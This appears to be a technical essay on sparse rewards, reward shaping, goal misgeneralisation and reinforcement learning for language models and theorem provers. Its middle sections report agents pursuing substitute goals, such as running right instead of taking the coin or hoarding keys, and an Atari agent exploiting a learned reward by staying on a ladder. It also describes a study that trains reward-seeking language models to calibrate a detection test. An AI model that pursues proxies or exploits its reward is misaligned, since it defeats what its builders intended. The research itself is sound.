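A potential can leave the best plan unchanged and still give a worse next step more immediate reward. On square 4 of the corridor, with the square numbers as the potential, finishing earns −3 and stepping back earns −1.3, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would step back. Finishing is still the better plan, because pacing forever from square 4 is worth −4.

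The ideal potential is the optimal value function V\*, which gives the score an agent can expect from each state if it acts perfectly from then on. For squares 1 to 4 of the corridor, V\* is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these numbers as the potential, every move right earns 0, including the last one, and every move left earns between −0.15 and −0.19, so the agent can choose perfectly by looking one step ahead. Klassen notes that this potential would make learning easy, and suggests that builders look for potentials that approximate V\*.

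But a planner with a sparse objective lacks an approximation of V\*. If the builder had one, the planner could use it directly as its heuristic. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that two learners make the same updates throughout training if one receives potential-based shaping rewards and the other receives none but starts with Φ as its estimate of each state's value. Under many common rules for choosing actions, they also behave identically. Bahrpeyma cautions that this result applies to learners that store their estimates in a table and may not hold for neural networks. Still, the equivalence shows that a builder who uses potential-based shaping is supplying a heuristic from outside.

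In Ng and colleagues' examples, as Klassen presents them, the builder must know where the goal is or which subgoals lead to it in order to choose a potential. In one example, an agent must reach the opposite corner of a grid, and each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The potential is minus a rough estimate of the number of steps left, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depends on how many flags it already has. A mathematician who could assign such numbers to partial proofs of the Riemann hypothesis would already know a good deal about how to prove it.

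Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the theorem to potentials that change during training. Each transition must use the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state, and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. A learner can therefore start with an inaccurate potential and improve it during training, but attempts that all score 0 give it no information for doing so.

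### How much data shaping saves

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives bounds on the number of steps a learner needs in a small environment whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. Without any help, the learner needs at least 2^(n₁−1) steps on average before its first success, and about 2^n₁ in total. An exploration bonus reduces the total to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and adding a shaping reward reduces it further, to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both numbers are 20, the totals are about a million, 840 and at most 42.

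The shaping reward in this example helps only after the first success, when it immediately spreads the information from that success. So with shaping alone, the learner still waits about half a million steps to succeed for the first time. Exploration removes the exponential wait, and shaping then cuts the number of steps by a further factor of 20.

A builder who knows roughly how much each state is worth can do better. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) assume in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that multiplying this rough version of V\* by some factor β gives an upper limit on the true value of every state. Their algorithm explores with novelty bonuses scaled by the rough values, and caps its value estimates at the upper limit. If the limit for one branch is 0.3 and another branch is worth 0.5, the learner soon stops visiting the first branch and everything beyond it.

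Gupta and colleagues prove that the main term in the learner's total loss then depends on the number of states that the rough values can't rule out, rather than the total number of states. How much this helps depends on the maze. In a simulated corridor with the start in the middle and the goal at one end, the rough values eliminated most of the exploration in the wrong direction, and the gain was large. The gain was much smaller in a corridor with the start at one end, where any exploration leads towards the goal. When the rough values were very inaccurate, learning slowed down, especially in mazes with few routes to the goal.

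The researchers made the rough values for these simulations by computing the true V\* and multiplying each state's value by a random factor. The results therefore measure how much a nearly correct heuristic helps a learner. They don't show how a builder would get one for a goal that nobody has reached.

### Planners keep the goal, but networks may not

For an explicit planner, the theorem shows that adding intermediate rewards derived from a potential does not change the goal. A potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, so an imperfect policy that falls 0.1 short of the best one with shaping also falls 0.1 short without it. The planner keeps its original utility function, and the builder can remove the potential at any time.

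A trained network usually has no separate slot for a goal. Training adjusts its weights until its behaviour earns a high reward in training situations, but many policies can do that and still behave differently elsewhere. The theorem covers which policies are optimal for a given environment and reward, but not which of them the network will learn or what it will do in a different environment. If training stops early, the theorem still limits how much reward the policy loses, but that loss could come from clumsiness or from a habit of collecting things that were useful earlier in training.

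Training itself can depart from the theory. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment with deep networks in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked. In the idealised setting, the constant shouldn't matter because it changes the value of every plan equally.

### The coin and the cheese

Training a network on the pure sparse reward, without shaping, does not guarantee that it learns the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained with pure rewards could still learn a different goal. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its builder rewarded.

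Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), indicates the scale of training involved, with agents practising on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. Even that much practice doesn't help an agent tell "get the coin" from "go right" if both always earn the same reward.

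Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that serves as a learned heuristic. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So one training run with one reward produced a heuristic that favoured the wall and a policy that went right, and neither was aimed at the coin.

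The same pattern appeared in a maze game where a mouse earns a reward only when it reaches a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and it could earn the reward by following either the colour or the shape. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

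The learned goal can also be a mixture. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In some new mazes, the network ignored the cheese and went to the top right, while in others it went to the cheese. This behavior is hard to describe as a single goal, even though training rewarded only reaching the cheese.

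More varied training reduced the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original failure, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level collected coins anywhere. In the maze, however, agents continued to rely on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

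This remedy is easy to apply to coins because an agent can succeed in thousands of slightly different levels. It is harder to apply to a goal that no one has reached. To teach a network to pursue a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, rather than some feature that usually accompanies a good proof, a builder would want examples of successful proofs without that feature, but no one has proved the hypothesis yet.

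### When the means earn the reward

Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, and a substitute may be easier because it gives more frequent feedback. They tested a case of this in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key did well. When the test had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

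Nobody had rewarded the agent for collecting keys, but it evidently learned to pursue them because they led to chests. Withholding intermediate rewards may therefore fail to produce an agent that pursues only the final goal, since an agent can learn to treat a useful step as a goal even when that step is never rewarded.

Explicit rewards for useful steps can produce a stronger version of the same error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) revisits a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. These functions tended to give a reward when success was only expected. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could repeatedly collect the reward for being there. In Private Eye, the agent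 moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, and mostly didn't jump up to catch him.

The corridor shows what went wrong on the ladder. Suppose the builder rewards the agent with the full value V\* of each square it enters, instead of the difference between potentials. From square 4, finishing gives a total reward of 1, while pacing between squares 3 and 4 forever gives about 9.5. The agent therefore does better by avoiding the goal, even though V\* is an excellent guide to the goal when the agent is rewarded only for changes in it.

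An agent's performance in training makes it difficult to tell which goal it has learned, so researchers are also developing direct tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) builds three language models with known targets to check one such test. The researchers instructed a model to act on behalf of its user, its grader or the leadership of OpenAI, and kept the runs in which its final action matched that authority's preference. They had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own aim, then trained it on the results. A good test should identify each model's target. These models learned by imitating edited transcripts, not from shaping rewards, so they can help calibrate a test for the effects of shaping but are not examples of those effects.

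### Does guidance leave traces in the agent?

These results support an argument that a pure single-goal agent is harder to build when the goal is sparse. To become competent, the learner needs intermediate rewards or easier substitutes for the goal. It develops habits of pursuing whatever those rewards favour, and some persist in the finished agent. The theorem prover that collects lemmas for their own sake would be one example. Extra computing power wouldn't necessarily help its builder.

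The argument is plausible for networks trained directly to act, but the experiments establish only part of it. They show that a trained agent can pursue substitutes, but they don't test whether shaped or unshaped training on the same sparse goal leaves more of them. The coin and cheese agents pursued substitutes without any shaping. An agent with such traces might also be just as indifferent to everything else. The maze agent added keys to its goals, but keys are no closer than chests to anything people care about.

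If the builder uses only potential-based rewards, the agent gains nothing by going round in circles or staying on a ladder, so it has no incentive to prefer the means to the end, at least in the training environment. But Gupta and colleagues report that builders rarely use potential-based shaping and that most applications rely on hand-designed rewards that may be biased. Potential-based rewards also can't prevent the CoinRun failure, in which the training reward was correct from the start.

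Builders can also remove the extra reward late in training, so that the agent finishes on the original objective. Bahrpeyma reviews methods whose influence fades with experience, some of which have been proved to lead the learner eventually to the solution of the original problem. Once shaping has made success common, the sparse reward also gives the agent useful feedback. In the corridor, an agent that still has a habit of stepping back once earns 0.590 instead of 0.729, so further training can eliminate the habit.

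But a final phase of training on the pure reward removes only habits that reduce that reward. An objective that gives 1 for any valid proof, however long, gives the same score to a proof with a hundred unnecessary lemmas. Unless the system runs out of time, the final phase won't train it to stop adding them. The habit of running right in CoinRun also didn't reduce the reward during training, and 200 million steps on the pure reward would not have corrected it. The builder would have to include situations where the habit lowers the reward, or add a time penalty, which slightly changes the objective.

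A more complete solution is to use the trained network only as a heuristic inside an explicit planner. The builder can then train it with any rewards that help, including badly shaped ones. Like FF's estimates in the delivery problem, the network affects only the order in which the planner examines plans, while the utility function still scores them. For a theorem, the utility function can be a proof checker. A network that overvalues lemmas may waste much of the search on them, but the planner will still accept only a valid proof of the right statement, and the utility function doesn't reward collecting more lemmas afterwards.

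The separation between the goal and the network's estimates is weaker when the planner can't search to the end of a plan. It then has to use those estimates to rank unfinished plans, so the network's errors affect its behaviour. A planner using the critic from CoinRun as its heuristic would take a coin within reach of its search, because the utility function would score it. If the coin were further away, the planner would head for the wall. More search reduces the network's influence, so a builder can use more computing power to make the agent follow its utility function more closely. This also requires an accurate world model and a utility function that can identify success in it, which are easy to supply for a formal proof and much harder for a steelworks.

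## What happens when language models are trained on tasks they never solve?

After training a language model to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers. The program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This reward is sparse when the model rarely solves a problem, and the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Developers have found several ways to address this, each of which adds information that the pass/fail score lacks.

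### A group of failures has no signal

In the most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and the checker scores them. Each answer then receives an advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (spread of the group + ε)
```

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

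If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so a single lucky success has a large effect. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. A group of 16 correct answers also has no effect, but then the model has little left to learn.

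| Success rate per answer | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Answers written per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 in 5 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 7 | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63 | 1,008 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 62,500 | 1 million |

Larger groups do little to change this. When successes are rare, a group of 64 is four times as likely to contain one as a group of 16, but it also takes four times as much compute to generate.

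Problems that a model never solves are common in practice. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on about 14,000 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, failed every attempt on 46.6 per cent of the problems, and the larger, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 25.8 per cent. But a model with a true success rate of several per cent on a problem is still quite likely to fail 32 times in a row, so the models would solve some of these problems with a few hundred more attempts.

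### Star graphs and the right kind of easy problem

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle with adjustable difficulty to study a model that never succeeds. The puzzle uses a star graph, which is a central point with several branches. The model receives a list of which points are connected and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. The hard version has ten branches of length ten.

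A solver that could follow a branch without mistakes would succeed one time in ten by picking a branch at random. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded during training when it was given only the hard graphs, so the reward was flat largely because the model could not reliably follow a branch.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods. One was a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two others, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, score each step of an answer separately. The last, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety. All four methods had a success rate of zero on the hard graphs after training, but they all worked on graphs with three branches of length three, which the model could already solve about 20 per cent of the time.

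The researchers then went back to the simplest method and changed only the training problems, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | What the model learned | Did it learn to solve the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Probably to search one branch after another | Yes |
| Two branches of length five | To explore two branches and then answer | No |
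| Five branches of length two | To look the answer up in the list | No |
| All three kinds | A method that worked on every kind | Yes |

Training on easy problems can help a model solve hard ones because the same weights produce the answers to both. Groups of answers to the easier graphs contain both successes and failures, so training changes the weights, and some of those changes also improve the answers to the hard graphs. Once the model occasionally solves a hard graph, it can learn from the hard graphs too. In this case, most of the ability came from practice on the easier graphs. A model trained only on the easier graphs, which had five branches of length five, solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs, and one trained on an equal mixture of easier and hard graphs solved about 85 per cent.

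The two failed mixtures show that adding easier graphs doesn't always help a model learn harder ones. A model can solve a two-branch graph by a shortcut that is useless with ten branches. Including every available kind of graph meant no one had to guess which would help, but this works only if the collection contains a suitable kind. The experiment used one small model, a toy puzzle and a limit of 24 hours or 1,000 training iterations for most runs, so it doesn't show how often suitable easier problems exist in mathematics or programming.

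### Why step-by-step rewards were also zero

VinePPO and Progress Rewards can reward good steps in answers that fail, but they score a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely. VinePPO has the model finish the answer several times (three in this experiment) from the point before a step and from the point after it. The step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it, so the advantage is zero if no continuation succeeds.

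Suppose one step raises the chance of success tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model tries three continuations from before the step and three from after it, all six fail 99.7 per cent of the time, and the step receives no reward. This calculation resembles potential-based shaping, with the model's own chance of success as the potential, so it needs a heuristic that a model with no successes lacks.

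Progress Rewards can take its estimates from a different model, called a prover. When Prakash and Buvanesh used the models that solved 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs as provers, 50 to 60 per cent of steps received a nonzero advantage. The model being trained still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike the model they were guiding. Even a frequent signal may not help if it reflects what a different model could do next.

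The method that encourages variety failed for another reason. When failure is nearly certain, its formula gives failed answers very large negative weights, so training pushes the model hard away from everything it writes until it produces gibberish. Keeping the model closer to its original behaviour prevented the gibberish, but the model still never succeeded.

### Credit for each test passed

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of partial credit to train a model to solve tasks it had always failed. The tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such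 as green, green, red, blue, blue. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

Training with a pass/fail reward from the start failed. The researchers instead began by rewarding each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched to the pass/fail reward. Fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct for about 450 more steps, after which the success rate jumped. The trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

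Each training step used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a correct program would appear about once every 13 steps. That is enough for the model to start learning from the pass/fail reward, although a success rate that low would look like zero on most charts.

This partial credit works where VinePPO fails because it doesn't require any answer to be fully correct. The checker runs each program and counts the tests it passes. If one program passes three out of ten tests and another passes six, the second gets the higher advantage, even if the model has never written a correct program. The tests provide information about the task that the model's failures alone don't. They turn the sparse objective into a graded one, and a fully correct program still gets the highest possible score.

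Passing more tests doesn't always mean being closer to a solution, though. A program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct, and it may have nothing else in common with a working program. This may be part of the reason why, on a harder family of puzzles, the partial reward for passing individual tests rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. The method also requires separate tests, and a proof with one faulty step has no obvious equivalent to them.

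Sun and colleagues also tried preparing the model with easier puzzles instead of partial credit. After some basic puzzles, they trained it on one of two intermediate families that were about equally difficult. The model learned to solve nearly all the target puzzles after practice at recognising repeating patterns, but practice at treating the tape as a number and comparing sizes did not prepare it for them. As with the star graphs, the easier problems helped when they required a similar method.

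### Working from a known solution

Two methods from 2026 use information that came with a problem to create successful answers where the model has failed. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) show the model part of a human solution and ask it to work out its own solution. They then train it on the correct solutions before reinforcement learning starts.

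They tested this on 4,428 olympiad-level problems with a version of Qwen3-4B. Given 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 68.6 per cent of them without hints and 70.8 per cent when shown the first 80 per cent of the human solution. With hints, it solved some problems it had missed without them (5.9 per cent of the total), but missed others it had solved (3.6 per cent). Some of the 5.9 per cent is probably luck, since two sets of 64 attempts would differ somewhat even without hints.

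The final benefits were modest. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two years of the AIME, an American school competition, and on a harder benchmark:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 16 answers per problem | 63.2 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| Hints first, then the same | 67.0 | 56.7 | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 64 answers per problem | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
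| Hints first, then the same | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

Writing four times as many answers helped at least as much as the hints on all three tests. With 64 answers per problem, hints added between 0.5 and 2.9 points, which is less than the 3.3 points one AIME problem is worth. Training directly on the human solutions worked much worse than training on the model's own versions of them, which suggests that a model learns best from solutions it could almost have written itself.

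LatentRevise, Guo and colleagues' method, needs only the correct final answer. It adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the words in the first 80 per cent of a failed attempt inside the network, making the correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending. If it reaches the right answer, the method converts the adjusted beginning back into words and adds the whole attempt to the training data.

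This method produced at least one correct attempt on about 40 per cent of the problems where every earlier attempt had failed. Guo and colleagues then trained models only on problems the models had failed in all 32 attempts, and tested them on four other sets of problems. The small model solved an average of 46.7 per cent of problems within 32 attempts before training, 44.8 after ordinary GRPO with groups of 8, 50.7 with groups of 16, and 53.5 with LatentRevise. LatentRevise also took less time than GRPO with groups of 16 (7.2 hours compared with 9.6). The larger model improved much less, from 64.4 to 65.1 per cent.

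Both methods make a sparse reward usable with less compute, but only for problems that someone has already solved. An unproved theorem has no human solution to draw hints from. LatentRevise has a similar problem, because the "final answer" to a theorem is the proof itself.

### How AlphaProof makes its own easier problems

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, can prepare for a hard theorem without knowing its proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how many remain, and a tree search uses these suggestions to look for a complete proof.

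The network first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. It then practised on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. If the resulting prover still can't prove a particular theorem, the system gives it special training for that theorem:

1. A language model writes variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Another program makes systematic changes to the theorem's assumptions and conclusions.
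2. The system uses promising variants to produce more variants, for up to 15 rounds, and ends up with hundreds of thousands.
3. A copy of the prover tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original theorem. Lean checks the results.
4. The network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs, and the system discards the failed attempts.
5. The process repeats with the improved network until it proves the original theorem or runs out of time.

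The system gives priority to problems that are new or that the prover solves only some of the time, over those it always solves or keeps failing. The variants therefore form an automatic curriculum for a theorem, much as self-play does for Go. As the prover improves, it masters some variants and begins to solve others that were previously too hard.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of training on variants of each. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, it solved 43.7 per cent using search alone for up to 12 hours per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. Training on variants raised this to 53.9 per cent with 50 chip-days per problem, and to 58.3 per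 cent with 500.

Reaching the last figure took 1,000 times as much computing as the search, so the variants may not account for all of the gain. Search alone gained 10.5 points when its budget rose from 2 minutes to 12 hours. If it kept gaining at the same rate for each tenfold increase in computing, it would reach about 56 per cent with 500 chip-days. But search might well level off before then, in which case the variants would account for more of the gain.

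Training on variants of a problem also doesn't change what AlphaProof has to prove, because the network only guides the search and Lean accepts only a proof of the original statement.

A curriculum like this needs variants that the prover can already solve, and solving them must teach it methods that also work on harder ones. A hash goal meets only the first condition. Finding an input whose hash starts with ten zero bits takes about a thousand guesses, so easy variants exist, but solving them doesn't help find an input with eleven. The olympiad problems met both conditions more often. Hubert and colleagues point out that these problems draw on a known, fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics may require new ones.

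### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve, which researchers call sharpening.

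Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

According to Sun and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that base models match or beat their trained versions when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, is large. Later results include similar cases. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3 per cent of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4 per cent. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, though this was a single run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*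 (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. This is good evidence of sharpening on easy problems but little evidence about hard ones, and the same paper finds that longer training brings a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

The best evidence that training can produce new abilities comes from problems that the base model never solved. Sun and colleagues started with a model that failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, and after training it solved every puzzle. In another experiment, they trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. On some new combinations of skills it had learned separately, its success rate rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. It still failed nearly every time when a problem needed a qualitatively different idea.

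*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also finds that some maths problems with no successes in 256 attempts become solvable during training. It attributes the usual fall in pass@256 to overtraining on problems the model already solves. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while using problems with higher success rates could lower it.

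Differences in training explain at least part of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports sharpening when a model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, but when it had not, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving. The same training run can therefore look like expansion or sharpening, depending on when researchers measure it. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. But they also gave the models worked solutions from a teacher, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce such a gain.

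The word "new" is also ambiguous, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to nine in ten, the original model could technically already produce it. In practice the ability is new, because nobody would have found the solution by sampling from the original model.

The two sides largely agree on how a model gets its first successes under a sparse objective, which is the more important question. A model learns nothing from a pass/fail reward when every answer in a group fails. Partial credit, related easier problems or a known solution can make success common enough for the reward to work, and the sparse objective then makes the model slower to build. Without any of these, more computing only lets the model make more guesses, as on the one-leaf tree.

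## Can an agent become competent on other goals and then be given a sparse one?

An agent trained only on a sparse goal may never achieve it even once. Its builder could instead train it on goals that provide more feedback and give it the sparse goal afterwards. This works only if the agent's competence carries over to a goal it never practised.

### What a replaceable goal costs

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that efficient systems tie their competence to particular goals. A planner that takes its goal as an input can switch goals at any time, but it has to compare many predicted futures whenever it acts. Designers avoid that computation by training a policy that maps each situation straight to an action. The policy is fast because it stores the results of learning to pursue one goal, so it may do very badly at another. A network trained only on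 one reward may also learn nothing about the parts of the world that don't affect that reward.

Suppose an agent works in a building with 1,000 rooms, each with four doors. If it always goes to the same room, it can store one direction for each room, or 1,000 entries. To get from any room to any other this way, it needs a million entries. A map of the doors takes only 4,000, but then the agent has to work out a route before each trip. A neural network can compress the million entries because many routes overlap, but it still has more to learn than a network with one destination. If a goal can reward any set of rooms instead of just one room, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible goals.

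Millidge treats complete separation of goals and competence as one end of a trade-off, and expects most systems to lie between the extremes. How quickly the required resources grow as systems become more general would then help determine whether the future contains a few general AI systems or many specialised ones.

When commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis requires only orthogonality in design, Millidge accepted the point and suggested "well factoredness" as a possible name for what he meant. Another commenter added that even a very weak form of the thesis is enough to make dangerously unaligned AI the default. These replies defend the thesis, but they don't help someone who wants to avoid the problem of sparsity by switching an agent's goal, because making the agent general still takes resources.

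The efficiency argument is incomplete when the goal is sparse, though, because Millidge compares a general agent with a more efficient specialist trained on the goal itself. If the goal is too sparse for training to begin, no such specialist exists. The builder also needs the agent to be general only until the sparse goal is in place, and can then train a smaller network to copy its behaviour.

### Turning failures into successes

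A goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an input, so its value function has the form Q(s,a,g): how promising action a is in state s when the goal is g. Training such an agent on hard goals runs into the usual problem that nearly every attempt scores 0. Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017, now widely known as hindsight relabelling:

1. The agent receives a goal g, tries to reach it, and ends in some other state h.
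2. The program stores the attempt with goal g and a score of 0.
3. It also stores a copy in which the goal is h and the score is 1.
4. The network trains on both versions.

The copy is accurate because those actions did lead to h. Every attempt therefore succeeds at some goal, so the value estimates can move away from zero before the agent has ever reached the goal it was aiming for.

For example, an agent has to set a row of twenty switches to a particular pattern of ons and offs, flipping one switch per step. There are about a million patterns, so random flipping rarely produces the right one. But each attempt ends in some pattern, and the relabelled copy, which treats that pattern as the goal, shows how to reach it. A network trained on enough of these copies can learn to flip whichever switches differ from the goal, a rule that also works for patterns the agent has never produced.

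The same method fails on the 20-bit password. Relabelling can teach an agent to enter any string it receives as a goal, but it can't show the agent which string is the password. To use relabelling, the builder must be able to describe the goal in the same terms as the states the agent reaches, as in the experiments where an agent practised reaching a single goal state.

Relabelling can also mislead when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent rolls a die, and the program always changes the goal to the number that came up. Every relabelled attempt is then a success, and an agent trained only on these attempts would learn to predict that it will roll a six whenever six is the goal. Keeping the original attempts in the training data reduces this error.

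The copies also cover only states the agent has reached. The switch rule is the same for every pattern, so practice on common patterns prepares the agent for rare ones. But if a rare state lies behind a latched door and no earlier goal required opening a latch, the agent may have learned nothing that would get it through.

### Learning skills before the reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning extends this approach from goal states to arbitrary rewards. Under the definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025), an agent trains without knowing which reward it will receive and must then act well as soon as it gets one, without further training or planning.

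An agent can become competent on other goals and then be given a sparse one because the states it visits depend on its behaviour, not on the reward. Suppose an agent following some policy can expect 2 visits to state A and 0.5 visits to state B, with later visits discounted. If a new reward gives 1 point per visit to A and 10 per visit to B, the policy is worth 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The builder can learn the expected visits in advance and multiply them by any reward later.

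In a large world, counting visits to every state isn't practical, so the program learns a list of numbers ψ(s) that describes each state, and treats every reward as a weighted sum of those numbers:

```
r(s) ≈ ψ(s) · z
```

The weights z represent the task. During training, the program tries out many randomly chosen weights. For each z it learns a policy, along with a prediction F(s,a,z) of how much of each feature the agent will accumulate if it takes action a and then follows that policy. When the real task arrives, the builder labels a sample of recorded states with their rewards, and the program finds the weights that fit best:

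```
choose z to minimise   Σ [ r(s) − ψ(s)·z ]²
then take the action with the highest   F(s,a,z) · z
```

This is a working goal slot, which may be as small as 50 numbers, but it can only hold goals that are weighted sums of the features. Di Ventura and colleagues prove that, for methods of this kind, the agent's loss of value is at most a multiple of the error in the fitted reward plus a multiple of the error in F. Better training can reduce the error in F, but the error in the fitted reward remains if the features can't express the reward.

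*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that a feature-based method would need one feature per state to handle every possible goal state, which means infinitely many in a continuous world. Forward-backward methods avoid choosing features in advance by learning two lists of numbers that together predict future visits to states. In theory they can handle any reward, but in practice the lists have limited length, so these methods also compress the world. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a grid of 104 squares, where they could calculate the errors exactly, and found that the total errors were similar but came from different sources.

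### Why a rare reward comes out blurred

A sparse reward is especially difficult to fit. Suppose the builder labels 10,000 recorded states with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Of these states, 1,000 are in the same room as the goal, including 50 at the goal. If the features show which room the agent is in but not where in the room, the best fit is a reward of 0.05 throughout the room. The agent then has a reason to enter the room but not to walk to the goal.

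The problem is easy to miss when error is measured in the usual way, by mean squared error, because predicting 0 everywhere already gives an error of only 0.005. The blurred reward has an error of 0.00475, so it explains only 5 per cent of the variation in the reward.

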